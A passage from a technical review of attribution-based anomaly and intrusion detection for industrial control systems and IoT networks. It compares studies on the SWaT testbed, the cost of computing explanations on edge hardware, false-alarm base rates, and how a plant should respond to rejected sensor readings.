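Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) explain such attacks in *From Graphs to Gradients* using a method from statistical physics. They tested it on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a working six-stage testbed. The inputs are continuous readings (such as levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry) and on-off values for pumps, valves, control commands and alarms.

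The method draws a graph that links components which depend on each other, based on the plant's layout and control logic. It then gives every state x of the plant an energy:

$$E(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} \phi_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \sum_i \phi_i(x_i).$$

The first sum runs over linked pairs and the second over single components. States that fit normal operation have low energy, and contradictory states have high energy. The basic score for a variable is how steeply the energy changes with it, |∂E/∂xᵢ|. For an on-off variable, the score is the change in energy when the variable switches.

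For example, suppose three sensors measure the same level, and the energy is half the sum of the squared differences between each pair. If they read 0, 1 and 1, their scores are 2, 1 and 1, so the sensor that disagrees with the others ranks first. With only two sensors, reading 0 and 1, both would score 1 and the method could not identify which was wrong. If an attacker falsified two of the three sensors to read 0 while the correct reading was 1, the correct sensor would get the highest score.

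A second score, the free energy, measures a variable's influence over many possible states of the plant. It fixes one variable, samples plausible values for the others, and computes

$$F(x_i) = \langle E \rangle - \frac{H}{\beta},$$

where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy, H is the remaining uncertainty about the other variables, and β sets how strongly the model favours low-energy states. For the highest-ranked variables, the method also computes the curvature of the energy, which shows how the influence of one variable depends on another.

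In the main example, an attacker fixes the first tank's level sensor at a low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the drain valve closed until the tank overflows. Evangelatos and colleagues report that their method's explanation matches this chain of events, but they give no scores for the sensor, pump or valve. The graph is undirected, so an engineer has to work out the order of cause and effect from the control logic.

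For the labelled attacks in SWaT, the top-ranked variable was always a true cause once the system included enough variables. GNNExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks and the only other method compared, stayed close to zero on this measure. However, another measure of ranking quality fell as Evangelatos and colleagues added variables, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in the top-ranked results.

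None of this shows that the method can detect adversarial inputs to a classifier. It explains an event already identified as abnormal, and its scores come from a model of the plant, not from a classifier's decision. Evangelatos and colleagues describe the method as resilient to adversarial perturbations, but they tested it with random Gaussian noise. They also consider it a strength that small changes in the input barely change the scores, but a detector of adversarial inputs relies on the scores changing.

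### How often attributions find the manipulated component

A broader test gave much less encouraging results. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) collected 156 manipulations of single sensors and actuators: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI (a water-distribution testbed) and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. Their anomaly detectors predict the plant's next state from earlier ones and raise an alarm if the total prediction error is too large.

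The simplest way to find the manipulated component is to pick the one with the largest prediction error. An earlier study located eight out of ten attacks on SWaT by inspecting the few largest errors. Across the five detectors that Fung and colleagues tested, the manipulated component had the largest error in only 8% to 39% of the detected cases, and its error was among the ten largest in 35% to 72%.

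They then tried attribution methods, including SHAP and LEMNA, a method designed for security applications, on the three neural networks. The table shows the average position of the manipulated component as a fraction of the list, so lower is better. A value of 0.2 means an operator would find it about a fifth of the way down.

| Ranking method and timing | Convolutional network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
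| Prediction error, at the alarm | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| SHAP, at the alarm | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 |
| LEMNA, at the alarm | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| SHAP, input starting with the manipulation | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA, input starting with the manipulation | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.107 |

At the moment of the alarm, both attribution methods did worse than the plain prediction error. Timing explains much of this. Each network takes the previous 50 time steps as input, so when an alarm comes early, most of the input is still normal. When it comes late, the disturbance has spread, and many components that weren't manipulated look abnormal. LEMNA did best when its input started exactly when the manipulation did, but an operator doesn't know when that was.

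With well-timed input, SHAP ranked manipulated actuators with continuous values in the top 4% to 6% on average, but on-off actuators only in the top 28% to 33%. Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones. A weighted combination of prediction error, LEMNA and a gradient-based method beat each of them alone, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

Newer methods account more for time and the links between sensors. *ShaTS* (2025) calculates Shapley values for groups of inputs, such as all the readings from one component or one stage of the plant. When an attacker manipulated a pump in SWaT's first stage, ShaTS and ordinary SHAP both ranked that pump first, but ShaTS gave it 82.1% of the attribution and SHAP only 11.6%. In two attacks on valves, both methods ranked a sensor first instead of the valve, but ShaTS identified the correct stage both times and SHAP did so once.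 Identifying the stage is an easier task, but it could still save an operator a long search.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses impossible inputs inside the explanation method itself. KernelSHAP's replacement values for a sensor can contradict readings from the rest of the plant, just as they can contradict each other in flow features. To score a sensor, Mishra and colleagues instead take replacement readings from three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. On SWaT, they measured the share of manipulated components that ranked in the top three or top ten.

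| Method | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Best version of the new method | 53.7% | 69.4% |

SWaT has 51 variables, so a random ranking would place a given component in the top three 5.9% of the time and in the top ten 19.6%. KernelSHAP was therefore no better than chance. The new method did clearly better, but it still left nearly half of the manipulated components out of the top three. This result is a reason for some caution about the near-perfect scores that Evangelatos and colleagues report on the same testbed, although the two teams used different measures and sets of variables.

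### Adversarial inputs in control loops

A plant's attributions might reveal tampering even if they often point to the wrong component, since a detector only has to flag an unusual pattern. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) comes closest to this use. It applies a modified SHAP to nuclear reactor signals to judge whether an anomaly comes from false data or another cause, such as a faulty sensor. However, the false data in that work comes from manipulating the reactor's signals, not from optimising an input to fool the detector.

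Fung and colleagues found that attackers can make attributions less accurate by manipulating several components together or by using stealthier patterns. With well-timed input, the average position LEMNA gave a manipulated component worsened from about 0.07 to 0.25 when the attack involved more than one component. Manipulating several components requires more access to the plant, but an attacker needs that access anyway to keep all the readings consistent.

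Attributions can also help attackers, because they show an intruder the same thing they show an operator: which measurements mattered. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, tested attacks on models that monitor electricity networks, including intrusion detection systems and power quality classifiers. Explanations reduced the attacker's uncertainty and guided changes to both feature rows and real traffic. Sánchez Collado also found that a moving target defence, which keeps changing parts of the system, could improve robustness by spreading importance over more features.

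Sánchez Collado also argues that tests in smart grids should use physically plausible changes that follow the communication protocols, because editing feature values alone ignores electrical laws and timing. *Resilient Intrusion Detection Models for Closed Control-Loop in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points to a lack of research on adversarial inputs in closed loops and suggests nuclear power plants and offshore gas rigs as use cases.

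A simulator in which the controller responds to false readings would be a safer starting point. Fung and colleagues' simulated chemical plant already works this way, and they have published the code. A researcher could use it to optimise false readings against both an anomaly detector and an attribution check, while the simulated process reacts to each reading.

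## Running cost, false alarms and the response to an alarm

A detector that caught every realistic attack would still be of little use if it couldn't keep up with the traffic or raised more alarms than anyone could check. A convenient test case for both problems is a network that carries a million flows a day, which averages about 12 a second, with many more at busy times.

### What an attribution costs

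Exact Shapley values are far too slow. The 39 features in CIC-IoT2023 have about 550 billion subsets, so a classifier that made a million predictions a second would need more than six days to explain one flow. Practical methods run the model a limited number of times instead:

- Integrated gradients needs a gradient at each point on its line. A gradient takes roughly as long as three predictions, so 50 points cost about as much as 150 predictions. PASA, the detector that adds noise to each input, explains both the original and the noisy copy, which doubles the cost.
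- DeepExplainer compares the input with every row in its background sample, so 1,000 rows take about ten times as much work as 100. Sharma and colleagues do not give the size of the sample they used for their SHAP autoencoder.
- KernelSHAP combines every sampled subset of features with every background row. With 2,000 subsets and ten rows, it needs 20,000 predictions per flow.

TreeSHAP avoids this sampling by using the structure of decision trees, but its speed depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* timed it on CIC-IoT2023 using an ordinary PC. The last column of the table scales those times up to a million flows.

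| Model | Predicting 5,000 flows | Explaining 5,000 flows | Explaining a million flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 5 minutes |
| Single decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 19 minutes |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 701 s | 39 hours |

The random forest could not keep up with a million flows a day when TreeSHAP had to explain them, although its predictions take only microseconds each. Its trees were up to 20 levels deep, compared with 8 for XGBoost, and TreeSHAP's computation time grows steeply with depth. The two models were almost equally accurate, so an operator who needs attributions could choose XGBoost and lose little accuracy. But the SHAP autoencoder and PASA both explain neural networks, so a version of either built on TreeSHAP would need its own tests.

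These times also apply only to large batches. XGBoost took 3.3 ms to explain a single flow, about 11 times as long as it took per flow in a batch of 5,000. A gateway that has to react quickly can't wait for thousands of flows to accumulate, so the single-flow time is more relevant.

### Claims of suitability and the hardware behind them

Sharma and colleagues conclude that their detector suits IoT environments. They ran it on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU, and do not report its latency on an IoT device.

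Bhusal and colleagues describe PASA as lightweight enough for devices with limited resources. They measured it and the four detectors they compared it with on a desktop computer with a 12 GB graphics card.

| Detector | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.7 ms | 2,744 MB |
| TWS | 5.1 ms | 2,576 MB |
| Feature squeezing | 8.5 ms | 2,645 MB |
| PASA | 15.6 ms | 2,701 MB |
| U-LOO | 54.0 ms | 2,801 MB |

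PASA and U-LOO, the only two methods that compute attributions, were the slowest. At 15.6 ms per input, a million inputs would take over four hours on that graphics card. Flows are much smaller than images and should take less time, but Bhusal and colleagues did not time PASA on traffic.

The 2.7 GB memory figure is a poor measure of how much memory attributions need. TWS computes no attributions and used only 125 MB less, so most of the memory probably went to the deep-learning software and the image classifier. Even 125 MB is far more than the smallest devices have. According to the review *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022), a typical microcontroller has between about one and a few hundred kilobytes of working memory.

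*Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) has a similar gap. It compares ways of explaining image classifiers meant for a Cortex-M7 microcontroller, but its timings, such as 45 ms for a batch of 16 images with the baseline method, come from the computer that ran the experiments.

### Measurements on small devices

*Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) gives the most useful measurement of how long SHAP takes on a small computer. A Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory used a recurrent neural network to forecast the temperature in a cold store for apples. Whenever the forecast left the safe range, the Pi also computed SHAP values, using 100 background records. The forecast took 228 ms and the explanation another 195 ms.

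This delay hardly matters in a cold store that sends readings every five minutes. On a network, a Pi that needed 195 ms per explanation could handle about five flows a second, less than half the average in the million-flow example. A smaller classifier might be much faster, especially since Taguta and colleagues attribute most of the delay to software overhead rather than the calculations.

Their results also show why tests on real hardware matter. The system took 555 ms to turn an incoming reading into a forecast, compared with 84 ms in their earlier simulation. Passing messages between programs took almost half of the 555 ms. The forecasting software used 727 MB of memory, but they measured this before SHAP ran, so the memory SHAP needs is unknown.

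In *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026), a study of connected medical devices, a neural network on a Raspberry Pi took 58 microseconds per prediction. At that speed, integrated gradients with 50 points would take about 9 ms and PASA's two sets about 17 ms, which would be fast enough for 12 flows a second. These are rough estimates, and software overhead like that in the cold store could make the real times much longer.

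The same study proposes using a Tsetlin machine, which classifies inputs with logical rules that people can read, so it needs no separate explanation step. It took about 0.23 ms per prediction. A detector might look for unusual combinations of matching rules instead of unusual attributions, but that would be a new method with its own weaknesses.

Computing attributions may not be the slowest step. *A-THENA* (2026), which presents an early intrusion detection system, measured conventional classifiers on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a smaller and cheaper board. Preparing the flow features took 664 ms and required complete flows, so even an instant classifier would have produced its result late.

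Published latencies for explainable intrusion detection systems can also leave out the time needed to compute the explanation. For example, the 32.1 ms per sample reported for a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Jetson Nano is an inference latency and may not include SHAP. The shared figure is also surprising because the devices are so different. The Jetson Nano has a small graphics processor with 128 cores, according to *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026).

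That study speeds up its model on the Nano with TensorRT, which converts a trained network into a form that predicts faster. The converted network only runs forwards, but integrated gradients and DeepExplainer also have to work backwards through the network. A fast prediction time on such a device is therefore a poor guide to how long the attributions would take.

### On the device, at the gateway or in the cloud

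An operator can run the detector on each device, at the gateway that connects the devices to the internet, or on a remote server.

| | Device | Gateway | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Often too little for attributions | Enough for small models and moderate traffic | Large GPUs available |
| Delay | No network trip | Short local trip | Trip over the internet |
| Privacy | Data stays on the device | Data stays on site | Traffic records leave the site |
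| Exposure of the model | Anyone who takes a device apart may copy it | Same risk, but only one machine to protect | Attackers can only send inputs and observe responses |
| Internet outage | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops working |

The gateway is usually the best compromise. It can monitor traffic from every device, including those too small to run a classifier. Taguta and colleagues prefer local processing to the cloud because of delays and lost connections, and their system kept forecasting when the internet failed. Local processing matters even more for intrusion detection, because a flood that saturates the internet connection could cut off a cloud detector when the operator needs it.

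Keeping the model in the cloud makes it harder to steal but doesn't stop attackers from training a substitute. Sending only attribution vectors to the cloud would not guarantee privacy, because someone who knows the model may be able to recover the features from the vectors.

The gateway could also share the work with a server, running the classifier and simple consistency checks on every flow and sending only doubtful flows to the server for attributions. This saves computing power and limits how much data leaves the site, but the defence then also depends on how well the gateway picks out doubtful flows.

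### Explaining fewer flows

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* compares several rules for choosing which flows to explain. The simplest is to explain only flows that the IDS labels malicious. On test data with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, this rule halved the work, but it explained none of the attacks that the IDS had missed. It would also fail to explain malicious flows disguised as benign.

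Explaining only uncertain flows, with a predicted probability of attack between 40% and 60%, saved more than 99.5% of the explanation work but left out nearly all the attacks, including most of those the model missed.

A third rule is to explain every flow the model labels malicious, plus any other flow whose predicted probability of attack exceeds a low threshold. For XGBoost the threshold was 0.65%, chosen to include about 95% of missed attacks. The rule saved 23% of the work on the balanced data, but only 2.6% on the original test data, where most flows were malicious. These results imply that it skipped about 47% of benign flows, so it would save nearly half the work on an ordinary network, where most flows are benign.

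The missed attacks in that test were ordinary network attacks, and an adversarial input could be harder to catch. An attacker who got the probability below 0.65% would avoid the attribution check.

An attacker could also send many harmless flows that trigger an explanation. If each explanation took 195 ms, 10,000 of them would keep a Raspberry Pi busy for more than half an hour. The operator would then have to decide whether to let waiting flows through unchecked or delay them.

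### Making each explanation cheaper

Exact Shapley values take much less computation with fewer features, because fifteen features have 32,768 subsets and ten have only 1,024. Removing some features may have little effect on classification. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* reports that removing the packet count, the feature with the highest attribution in Sharma and colleagues' classifier, changed XGBoost's F1 score by less than 0.0001. But a shorter attribution vector may give the detector less evidence of tampering.

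Grouping related features avoids discarding any of them. For example, a defender could combine all packet-length features into one group and all TCP flags into another. With eight groups, an exact calculation needs 256 subsets. However, the detector would miss changes within a group, such as attribution moving from the average packet length to the maximum.

Training a second neural network to predict attributions is faster still. The defender computes attributions for many flows in advance to train the network, and each new flow then needs only one pass through it. The network's predictions are least accurate on inputs unlike its training data, and adversarial inputs may be among these. Large errors might make those inputs easier to detect, or they might hide the change in attributions. An attacker who knows about the second network could also target it directly.

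### How many alarms are real

Suppose 100 of the million daily flows are adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.45%, the rate that Sharma and colleagues measured. It catches 99 adversarial flows but also flags about 4,500 of the other 999,900, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of all flows is adversarial and the detector has a true positive rate TPR,

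$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}} .$$

The table shows how this share changes if the detection rate stays at 99%.

| Adversarial flows per day | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 99 | 4,500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.45% | 990 | 4,500 | 18% |
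| 100 | 0.045% | 99 | 450 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.045% | 990 | 450 | 69% |

The first row uses the strictest threshold that Bhusal and colleagues tested for PASA. Raising the detection rate would hardly help in any of these cases. With 100 adversarial flows a day, perfect detection would add one true alarm a day.

If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, 4,600 alarms a day would take about 380 hours, or 48 people working a full day. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

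Sharma and colleagues tested on 10,000 clean inputs, too few to confirm such a low rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 inputs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day. Testing would need hundreds of thousands of clean flows, preferably from the network where the detector will run.

The 2% figure may also be optimistic, because the autoencoder's false positive rate on benign traffic could be far above 0.45%. At the 19% rate estimated earlier, it would raise 190,000 false alarms a day.

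The intrusion detection system also raises false alarms. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, XGBoost wrongly flagged 0.46% of benign flows and the random forest 0.23%. On a million benign flows, these rates would produce about 4,600 and 2,300 false alarms. Adding a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.45% to the XGBoost system could therefore nearly double the total.

Combining alarms can reduce the workload. If a new thermostat triggers 200 alarms in an hour, an analyst can treat them as one case. The operator could also raise an alarm only if a second check agrees. If both checks had the same error rates and their errors were independent, this would produce about 20 false alarms and 98 true ones a day. But two checks on the same flow are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

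### Responding to a flagged flow

Bhusal and colleagues mention discarding the input or alerting a person as possible responses. In the million-flow example, automatic discarding would reject about 45 legitimate flows for every adversarial one. Alerting a person avoids that harm but creates the workload described above.

Discarding may also come too late. If the IDS needs a complete flow to compute its features, the packets have already reached their destination by the time it raises an alarm. It can still block the device's later traffic, but the harm from blocking it by mistake depends on the device, ranging from the nuisance of losing a smart speaker for an hour to the possible danger of losing a medical alarm.

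Holding the traffic until someone checks it has the same problem if the check takes minutes. A simple fallback rule may be better, such as having the gateway limit a flagged device to its normal packet rate and the servers it usually contacts. That would weaken a flood and barely affect a healthy device, but it would do little against someone stealing a small file through a server the device already uses.

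Attackers can also exploit any automatic response. An attacker who could add packets to another device's traffic might set off the detector to get that device blocked. This could be easier than an ordinary adversarial attack, because the attacker doesn't need to fool the classifier.

### Rejected readings in a control loop

A controller in a physical plant needs regular readings, so rejecting one has consequences even if the reading was false. The water tank in the previous section fills at 2.5 centimetres a minute. If the detector rejects its level readings and the controller keeps using the last accepted one, the water will rise 25 centimetres in ten minutes without the controller reacting.

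An attacker who froze the sensor's reading would achieve the same result. Provoking rejections could therefore be an attack in itself, and the false readings would not need to look normal.

Accidental rejections would also be common. A sensor that reports once a second sends 86,400 readings a day, and a false positive rate of 0.45% would mean rejecting about 390 of them. These would do little harm if they were spread out evenly, since the tank's level changes by less than half a millimetre in a second. But false alarms are likely to cluster when the plant behaves unusually, such as during a start-up or after a pump fails, which may be when the controller most needs accurate readings.

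The controller can estimate the missing level from the inflow and outflow instead of keeping the old value. This works for a while, but errors accumulate. If the flow meter reads 2% too low, the estimate falls another 3 centimetres below the real level every hour. The attacker may also have altered the flow reading, so the estimate should rely on sensors that are hard to reach through the same network.

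If rejections continue, the plant can switch to a safe state or hand control to an operator. The safe state depends on the process. Closing the inlet stops the tank from overflowing, but closing the valve on a cooling system could cause overheating. Engineers have to choose the safe state and the longest acceptable gap in the readings for each process. A separate safety device, such as a float switch that stops the pump at a fixed height, can prevent an overflow even if the detector and the controller both fail.

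Taguta and colleagues' cold-store system waited for a reading from a vibration sensor before each temperature forecast, so losing that sensor would stop the forecasts even if the temperature sensor still worked. Over 24 days, dead batteries, power cuts and lost connections caused five long interruptions, totalling 79 hours without forecasts. The system only monitored the room. If it had also controlled the cooling, it would have needed a safe way to run during those hours.
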